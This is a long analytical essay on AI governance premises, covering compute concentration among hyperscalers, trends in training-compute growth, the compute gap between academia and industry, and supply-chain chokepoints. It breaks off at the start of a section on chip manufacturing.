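# Technical premises of early AI governance that proved durable

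## What early AI governance assumed about the technology

AI governance is the study and practice of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Between 2018 and early 2024, many researchers in the field came to think that the most practical way to govern AI was through its hardware. They based this view on a few factual claims. A small number of firms own most of the computing power that AI needs, and the best chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Training the most capable models costs more every year, and the amount of computing power used to train a model is a fair guide to what it can do. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can find them, count them and deny people access to them.

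Claims like these are premises, meaning factual claims about a technology or its industry on which a policy argument depends. A premise can be true even if the policy based on it is foolish, so the two need to be judged separately. Most premises also have a strong form, such as "training compute predicts capability", and a weak form, such as "more compute helps". People tend to argue from the strong form and defend the weak one when challenged.

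### How developers train and run a model

Nearly all the AI at issue is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself using examples and nobody writes out the rules of the task. One example is GPT-3, a text generator that the company OpenAI released in 2020. Ben Buchanan describes how it was made in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They set up a network with about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Then they trained it by running powerful computers for days, having the network predict the next word and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Training produces a file of numbers, which anyone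 who has it can copy like any other file.

Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. A single inference needs far less arithmetic than a training run, but a popular model is run so many times that inference needs more in total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites estimates that inference took 60% of the energy Google spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and about 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

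Both jobs use compute, the field's term for computing power. The word can mean a quantity of operations or a rate of operations per unit of time, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, a research series from the effective altruism community, uses it in both senses. Training compute is a quantity, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Most of those operations are part of matrix multiplication, which the computer repeats an enormous number of times. An ordinary computer's central processor has a few powerful cores suited to doing a few tasks at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) has many weaker cores that work in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs this way to draw images, and the design turned out to suit neural networks very well. The best-known demonstration came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural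 network called AlexNet in an image recognition contest and became the first to get the error rate below 25%. They had trained it for five to six days on two GPUs.

An AI chip is a GPU or other processor specialized for AI, for instance one that stores numbers at low precision so that each calculation takes fewer transistors. In *AI Chips* (CSET, 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann estimate that such chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors on AI tasks. They calculate that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of the improvement that Moore's Law (the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years) once brought.

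Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time, now link thousands of AI chips into one system and house it in a data center, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues describe a 20,000-chip machine at Amazon that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A large site can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from training for longer and 27% from better chips.

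### Why attention settled on compute

Buchanan offered one sentence as all that policymakers need to know about AI: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Computer scientists had long used the same division. All three depend on a fourth input, human talent.

A government that wants some say over AI could try to control data, algorithms or chips. Data and algorithms are information, and once somebody publishes them, copying costs next to nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. But while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Khan and Mann's CSET report focuses on chips because software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets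 for controls. That argument shows only that compute is easier to govern than the alternatives, not that it is easy to govern. The early texts also had to make a case based on compute itself, and each made a different one.

In an early paper, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that most accounts of AI mentioned hardware only for its sheer power, and he asked where the computing happens and who makes the equipment. He expected training to stay in a few central facilities because it needs so much energy and processing, while low-power specialized chips would let inference spread to phones and vehicles. He also reported that Nvidia held 72.8% of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2017, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other firms design, held 59% of the contract manufacturing market in 2016. He concluded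 that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than data or software. He thought techniques such as self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, would push further toward concentration, because they let developers substitute compute for data and so favor companies already rich in compute.

Hwang said little about how fast AI was advancing. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, roughly tenfold a year and more than 300,000-fold in all. Like Hwang, they named three inputs to progress, and they chose compute because it is "unusually quantifiable" while the others are hard to track. They measured the compute used to train a single model because they thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best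 models are.

"AI and Compute" estimated the number of operations used to train AI systems in two ways, and much later work depends on the same kind of estimate. It counted the operations directly when a paper described the network in enough detail. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, where both methods were possible, the first gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and the second about 5.0 × 10¹⁷. The estimates were meant to be right within a factor of two or three, which is loose for most purposes but good enough for a quantity that had grown 300,000-fold.

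Khan and Mann's central claim was that developers without the newest AI chips could not keep up at a reasonable cost. Training a leading model could cost tens of millions of dollars even on the best chips, and older AI chips would raise the overall cost at least tenfold, mostly through their electricity use. This gap made control of the newest chips matter much more than it would if older ones worked nearly as well. Khan and Mann also observed that American firms dominated chip design and design software, that American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms ran most of the sufficiently advanced factories, and that American, Dutch and Japanese firms controlled the market for the equipment inside them. The concentration of the supply chain in a few countries made export controls feasible.

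By February 2024 Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, could gather all this into four properties of compute.

- Compute is detectable. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that draws tens of megawatts, and a building like that is hard to miss.
- It is excludable. Chips are physical, so their holder can keep other people from using them.
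- It is quantifiable. Anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a very few companies dominate several key steps, and new suppliers cannot enter quickly.

They also rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four scales.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
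|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's ratings are judgments, and the text qualifies some of the "high" marks. An observer who spots a data center still cannot tell which model is inside it, or whether the machines are doing AI at all. Detection would be harder if someone built underground or spread training across many sites. Quantifiability can refer to two easily confused tasks, counting the chips in a building and adding up the compute used for a particular model. The second had no fully standardized method in 2024.

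All of these writers recognized that the facts could change. Hwang warned that the advantage "may not be permanent", because machines might learn from fewer examples and need less compute, and dependence on hardware might itself push researchers to find ways around it. Khan and Mann wrote that the lead of the United States and its allies could disappear, especially given China's efforts to build an advanced chip industry. Sastry and colleagues wrote that the facts about the supply chain "could change over time". In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter companion piece, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argued that better algorithms and chips make any fixed level of capability cheaper to reach, and therefore harder to detect or withhold, but that the very best models would probably stay with a few developers for as long as extra scale keeps improving performance.

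That last warning is the most useful of the four because it specifies a mechanism and what that mechanism would affect first. A bare statement that things may change is honest, but it is not a prediction, so its author should get no credit for it whatever happened later.

### The premises, with their dates

Five premises come out of these texts.

1. Concentration: in February 2024, a few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, owned most of the data centers outside China that could train large models.
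2. Chokepoints: in February 2024, advanced AI chips depended on supply steps with very few suppliers and no quick substitute, above all TSMC's factories and the machines, sold only by the Dutch firm ASML, that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography).
3. Traceability and excludability: in February 2024, an outside authority could find large concentrations of AI chips, and whoever held the chips could deny them to others.
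4. Rising cost: in April 2020, training a leading model could already cost tens of millions of dollars, and CSET expected computing power for AI to become "increasingly expensive".
5. Compute as driver and measure: from May 2018 on, more training compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, and by February 2024 Sastry and colleagues rated the amount used among the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact.

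The fifth premise depends on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add compute, data and parameters. The fourth rests on simple arithmetic. According to figures in Sastry and colleagues, training compute for notable systems doubled about every six months, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so the cost of training these systems rose.

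### How to judge them

Buchanan later worked in the Biden White House. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he said that many of his 2021 hypotheses had come true, including the centrality of computing power. He may well be right, but people tend to judge their own work generously, and "centrality" doesn't specify which claim about computing power came true.

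Each premise can be divided into a level, a trend, a cause and a policy consequence. The level is how things stood at the time, such as Nvidia's 72.8% share of the GPU market, and the trend is where they were heading. The cause is whatever kept them that way, and it largely determines whether the level will last through a change in how developers build AI. The policy consequence is what someone meant to do with the premise, and it determines how exact the premise has to be. An official who wants a short list of companies to contact can tolerate a market share that falls from 90% to 60%, but a legal reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, like the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, requires a fairly close relation between operations and capability.

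| Premise | Level | Trend | Cause | Policy consequence | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few firms own most large AI data centers | The group stays small | Few others can pay for the scale | Rules reach most compute through a few owners | No group of about ten firms holds most AI compute |
| Chokepoints | One or very few suppliers at key steps | Rivals stay years behind | Decades of accumulated skill and capital | Control of one step limits everyone's output | A rival makes comparable chips in volume without that supplier |
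| Traceability and excludability | Large sites are visible and holders can refuse access | Still true as sites grow | Chips are physical and need power | Reporting rules and export controls can bite | Large sites routinely stay hidden, or barred buyers get about what they would have bought openly |
| Rising cost | Tens of millions of dollars a run in 2020 | Upward | Compute grows faster than chips get cheaper | Rules can cover the frontier and spare small developers | Frontier runs cost the same or less for several years |
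| Compute as driver and measure | The most capable general models used the most compute | More compute keeps paying off | Scaling laws | A compute threshold picks out the models that matter | Developers with far less compute regularly match the frontier at the same date, or training compute no longer ranks models by capability |

Ideally, the original writers would have filled in the last column themselves, before the outcomes were known. They mostly did not, and anyone who fills it in during 2026 already knows much of the record. The best available safeguard is to take the terms from the dated text and set the condition before looking up the current figure. "About ten firms" and "several years" are judgment calls, and a reader could reasonably draw those lines elsewhere, but it would be harder to justify drawing them after seeing the evidence.

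Five verdicts are enough to classify the premises. A premise held if its strong form is still true in December 2026. It held in a weaker form if the exact claim is false but a more general one is true and still supports some of the policy. It held for a time if it was true for some years but no longer is. It failed if events met the failure condition and nothing useful remains of it. It is undecided if the evidence is missing or points both ways. Parts of the same premise can get different verdicts, and a level can persist long after its cause has gone.

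### A worked case: the doubling time of training compute

The claim that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every three and a half months is a good one to practice on because it is exact and eight years old. OpenAI first published the figure as 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves, and later corrected it to 3.4. Compute had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of late 2017. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and concluded that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. The exact rate fails as a forecast if a later measurement of the largest runs rules out anything close to it.

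Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, or a doubling time of about 4.6 to 6 months. The earlier figure of 3.4 months is well outside that range.

A small difference in doubling time compounds into a large difference in compute. Over six years, doubling every 5.2 months multiplies compute by about 15,000, while doubling every 3.4 months multiplies it by about 2.4 million. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with about 1.5 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero by OpenAI's. At the 2018 pace of doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would have trained a model with as much compute as Grok 4 in early 2021.

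The two series measure slightly different things. OpenAI's mixed image classifiers, translation systems and game-playing programs, and it ended on AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large run for its time, which made the trend steeper. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports signs that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 and has since run at about fourfold a year across all kinds of model. Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from where OpenAI's data happened to stop. This barely changes the verdict, because no later series for the largest runs shows a doubling time near 3.4 months.

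The same Epoch AI analysis found that training compute for notable language models as a whole grew as fast as ninefold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, doubling in under four months. That rate is close to the 2018 figure, but it does not support the 2018 claim, which was about the largest training runs. Language models were catching up with a frontier that other kinds of AI had already reached.

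The trend continued in the same direction but not at the same rate, so the 2018 claim held in a weaker form. Amodei and Hernandez, writing for OpenAI, had not promised more than that. They wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long this one would last, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth in compute astoundingly fast and asked what would happen if it continued. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post on the debate, reports that both he and Ben Garfinkel thought AI could not keep advancing at that pace. The critics were right that compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months. A later CSET report, also titled *AI and Compute*, went further. It judged that the growth could not last long, that a slowdown might already have begun, and that progress would require a partial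 shift away from ever more compute. The report measured past growth by a 2020 model that had used 600,000 times the compute of its 2012 predecessor, which implies a doubling about every five months. Epoch AI's figure for the years since 2020 is a doubling every 5.2 months. The forecast of an early slowdown therefore failed, because growth continued at nearly the pace CSET had thought unsustainable.

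OpenAI said that compute was growing fast, and it kept growing fast. The skeptics said that the growth would slow, and it is slower than a doubling every 3.4 months. Both statements are true, but they leave out the growth rate, which is the part somebody could have used. If a premise survives only because its defenders have made it vaguer, the exact version should be recorded as false before asking what the vaguer version still supports. Here the vaguer version supports the original advice to prepare for more capable systems, since fivefold growth a year is ample reason to do so. But anyone who relied on the 3.4-month figure in 2020 to plan six years ahead would have overestimated compute by a factor of about 160.

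## Concentration of computing power among a few firms

The concentration premise was that, in February 2024, a few hyperscalers owned most of the data centers outside China that could train large models. People who repeat it often leave out the date and the exclusion of China. The shortened claim, "AI compute is concentrated", can mean that few firms own the chips, that few firms use them for frontier AI, or that the same few firms will remain dominant. One of these can be true without the others. For example, OpenAI probably uses more compute than any other AI developer but owns almost none of it.

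A rule requiring chip owners to report their largest customers depends on there being few owners, while a licensing scheme for the most capable models depends on how many developers can build them.

### Who owns the chips

The claim that a group of about ten firms owns most AI compute has held up. Epoch AI estimates that just five firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

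Google is the largest owner of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits it with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Almost 4 million of Google's total comes from TPUs, AI chips that it designs for itself.

Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from financial data. It divides chip vendors' reported revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, then splits those chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the individual companies, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The owners of Google's and Amazon's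 own chips are easier to identify, because through 2025 nearly all of those chips stayed with the company that designed them.

The weakest step in Epoch AI's estimate is the split of Nvidia's sales. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024, and Epoch AI had to extend them through 2025, when sales nearly tripled. The unit is also crude because it compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory and software, so two fleets of the same nominal size can differ in what they can do. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the five companies' share at about 60% at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds later. The revision changed the estimated share by three or four percentage points, about half the size of the rise being measured. Both versions still show the share rising and put it well above half.

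Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total by the same estimates. That excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%, and even the high end is below Google's share alone. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Despite owning far fewer chips, Chinese developers release models that come fairly close to the best American ones, which is evidence about how much compute a good model takes.

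### How concentrated is a 71% share?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with five equal leaders, even if the top five firms have the same combined share in both.

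Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's totals for each hyperscaler, and Epoch AI's documentation also covers the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI. AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
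| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 | 17.3% | 298 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3% | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total for these seven | 15.65 | 78.3% | 1,260 |

There is no full list of who owns the remaining 22%, but those owners can't change the index much. If there are thousands of tiny owners, they add almost nothing. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no remaining company should have more than 4.3%, and five companies of that size would add about 90 points. The index therefore lies between about 1,260 and 1,350. Epoch AI puts Google's fleet at 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents, and that uncertainty could move the index by about another 100 points either way.

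Chip ownership scores 1,260 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, about the same as a market of eight equal firms. That is moderately concentrated under the merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, which call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The supply chain behind the chips is more concentrated. The market for EUV machines scores the maximum of 10,000 because ASML is the only seller, and Nvidia's 72.8% share of the GPU market in 2017 would by itself add 5,300 points to that market's score.

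The early texts tended not to separate concentration in chip manufacturing from concentration in the ownership of compute. Sastry and colleagues gave compute a "high" rating for concentrated supply, which was right for factories and lithography machines, but readers could easily have assumed it also applied to ownership, which is much less concentrated. How much this matters depends on the policy. A reporting rule could cover 78% of the world's AI compute by reaching just seven owners. Cutting off a developer is harder, because every large owner has to refuse to supply it.

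### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI's ownership data attribute rented chips to their owner, so Epoch AI built a second dataset to track who uses the compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, covers five frontier developers and counts all the compute they use for research, training and inference.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
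|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power draw of the models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI gave that number a wider margin of error because OpenAI is a direct competitor.

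The estimate for DeepMind starts with the roughly 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, of which perhaps 69%, or 3.42 million, were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI makes an informed guess that work related to DeepMind takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. That is 46% overall, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty in the 35% and 57% figures is the main reason the estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess about how much of its fleet is used to choose advertisements and videos for Facebook and Instagram users.

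The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers used about 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running. The five developers' share would then be higher but probably still just under half, because a longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had already concluded in May that the five probably used less than half.

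The claim that frontier developers use most AI compute was false at the end of 2025. Much of it went to recommendation systems, smaller language model companies, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things. An inspector looking for large clusters of AI chips would find many that have nothing to do with frontier models.

Few developers still operate at this scale, but the index is a poor way to show it. If the five developers' compute is treated as the whole market, the index is about 2,200, which appears highly concentrated. However, any market of five firms scores at least 2,000, so nearly all of that figure results from counting only five firms. Measured against all running AI compute, the same developers contribute only about 330 points. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, sensibly recommends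 drawing the market boundary where substitution becomes hard. Here, the market would include every fleet that could be switched to frontier training, and nobody has measured those fleets. The user data also omit Chinese developers, whom Epoch AI has not yet covered.

Companies do not need to own chips to build frontier models, as OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier on rented machines. Renting is sometimes raised as an objection to the whole premise, but it weakens the premise less as the early texts used it, because the companies renting out the machines were mostly the same hyperscalers. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

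### The gap between industry and universities

The first careful evidence that few organizations could use compute on this scale came from comparing companies with universities. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study what happened after 2012, when AlexNet's victory suddenly made GPUs important to AI research. It used conferences in other parts of computer science, which the change had barely affected, to estimate how many papers each group would otherwise have published at AI conferences.

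Large technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than that estimate, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attributed these differences to a "compute divide". The evidence for this cause is weaker than the publication counts, because they inferred it from the words in the papers and had no records of anyone's hardware. Companies were also hiring away professors and held large private datasets, which could produce the same pattern.

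Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs' share of these models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry teams working alone made 81% in 2022. Among self-supervised models, which learn from unlabeled data as language models do, the largest from an academic-led team used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest, even though the team had access to a national laboratory's supercomputers.

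Money explains much of the gap in computing power between universities and corporate labs, but Besiroglu and colleagues list other causes. Running thousands of chips together takes dedicated engineers, whom universities seldom employ. Many leading corporate labs also belong to cloud companies or have partnerships with them. Academics work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute, so part of the gap reflects what they choose to study.

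The gap in computing power between industry and academia has since widened. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Universities have almost stopped making large models, but they can still do important research on them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the share of accepted papers at eight major conferences that were about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Most of the projects used between one and eight GPUs.

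### Whether the same firms stay on top

Rankings so far suggest that the largest chip owners have stayed the same. An Epoch AI ranking published on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, listed Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest in mid-2024, and the same four led at the end of 2025. The two rankings use different units and count different chips, so the names can be compared but not the numbers.

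Keeping their position for eighteen months was a greater achievement for the leading firms than it looks. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips in place at the end of the year had been there for less than twelve months, and the leaders had to buy their position again almost from scratch. At that rate of growth, a past lead does not protect a firm for long, and a figure from the end of 2025 could already be well out of date.

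New companies did enter the market for large-scale computing power. CoreWeave went from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to about 520,000 two years later. Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. The most striking case is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It had over half a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its parent SpaceX had about 1.4 million by mid-2026. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, and it later agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google starting in October.

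A newcomer with enough money can join the leading group within about two years, which counts against any version of the premise that assumes a fixed list of firms. New entrants did not spread ownership more widely, however, since the five hyperscalers' share rose over the same period. A regulator working from a list of companies would have had to update it but not lengthen it much.

AI developers may be the next to change who owns computing power. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own outright, and Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". Nvidia has reported that hyperscalers' share of its data center revenue slipped in the quarter ending January 2026, when other customers led its growth. Even a crash in AI spending might not break up the leading group, because dominant firms could absorb their failing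 rivals, as railroads once did, Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*.

### Why the number of firms stayed small

Economies of scale are the usual explanation for this concentration. Hyperscalers get a modest discount on chips, paying about 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. Nvidia also invests in smaller clouds so that a few big buyers won't dominate its market. Hyperscalers can save more by designing their own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's newest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. Designing a chip is a large fixed cost, so it pays off only for a company that will install the chip in enormous numbers.

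Foundation models also offer economies of scope, meaning savings from using one thing for many purposes. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek pointed out that the same model, with only minor changes, can plan a holiday or check computer code. They predicted that the market for the most advanced models would have few firms.

Access to capital is another barrier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts combined capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. Very few companies can pay for a share of that out of profits. But this barrier may have weakened, at least for a developer whose sales are growing fast. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

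Long contracts help established firms. Cloud deals for AI often run for about five years, and Meta's $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave lasts until the end of 2031. These contracts tie up much of the existing capacity, so a latecomer has to wait for new chips or buy out another firm. Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price for Colossus.

None of this fully explains why the number of frontier developers stayed small while the market for their products grew quickly. A growing market normally makes room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained the exceptions in terms of sunk costs, meaning spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market.

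Suppose customers spend S a year on a product and N identical firms share the market. In a standard textbook model of competition, each firm earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. New firms enter until those earnings just cover F, which gives N = √(S/F). If S is $100 billion and F is $1 billion, the market supports ten firms. If S grows to $400 billion and F stays the same, it supports twenty.

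But firms may be able to choose F. If a company can win customers by spending more on research, a bigger market gives each rival a reason to spend more. If F rises to $4 billion as the market grows to $400 billion, N stays at ten. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition determines how much firms spend. He showed that where this spending wins enough customers, concentration cannot fall below a certain level, however large the market becomes.

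Frontier AI companies seem to be responding to their rivals' spending by spending more themselves. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025. The part of Google's accounts that mostly covers shared AI research grew from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Meta spent about $15 billion on a deal to hire the head of one data company, and promised its new lab as much compute as anyone in the industry. The cost of training runs is also rising.

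Sutton's argument holds only while extra spending buys a noticeably better model, so it would fail if cheap models became good enough for most customers. It also explains the small number of frontier developers better than the small number of chip owners. A company can rent out a few thousand chips without trying to outspend Google on research, and dozens of small cloud companies do. The theory predicts a minimum level of concentration but not which firms will lead, so it does not support the claim that today's leaders will stay ahead.

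### Why developers cannot outgrow the world's supply

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. The world's total AI compute has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A developer's compute can grow faster than the total only if its share increases, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

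If a group of developers starts with share s of the world's AI compute, and its compute grows g times a year while the world's grows w times, its share after t years is s × (g/w)ᵗ. Epoch AI's example starts OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 20%, close to the 15% to 20% they probably had at the end of 2025, and assumes their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share would then double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After 5.6 years they would need every AI chip in the world.

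The two developers could reach that limit sooner. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate, and at that rate the two developers' share would reach 100% in under three and a half years. They would be constrained well before then, since they would have to outbid Meta's advertising business and everyone else for the remaining chips.

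Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet slowed their spending growth. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Once the two companies can no longer take a larger share of the chip supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require worldwide capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

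Progress could continue even if spending stopped growing, because flat spending still adds new chips every year, and each generation is better than the last. Counting operations also leaves out some improvements. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold.

Use of AI compute would become much more concentrated than it is now if a forecast by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, proves right. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and the new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If each company reached a 30% share, the two would add 1,800 points to a concentration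 index of compute use, considerably more than the total for chip ownership at the end of 2025.

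## Chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips

Nearly all of the world's AI chips come from the same few factories, which buy their most important machines from one firm. The chokepoint premise of February 2024 was that advanced AI chips depended on production steps like these, which had very few suppliers and no quick substitute.

Deciding what counts as quick is harder than counting suppliers, because it depends on how the chokepoint will be used. Five years is a reasonable period, since it is long enough for governments to write and enforce rules and covers several generations of AI models. Counted from February 2024, it ends in early 2029, so the test is not over.

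A chokepoint also differs from a shortage. Buyers in 2026 struggled to get many kinds of chip, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes tight supply even for some older manufacturing processes. More factories can end a shortage like that, but a chokepoint persists because would-be rivals don't know how to do the work, however much money they have.

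### From a design to a working processor

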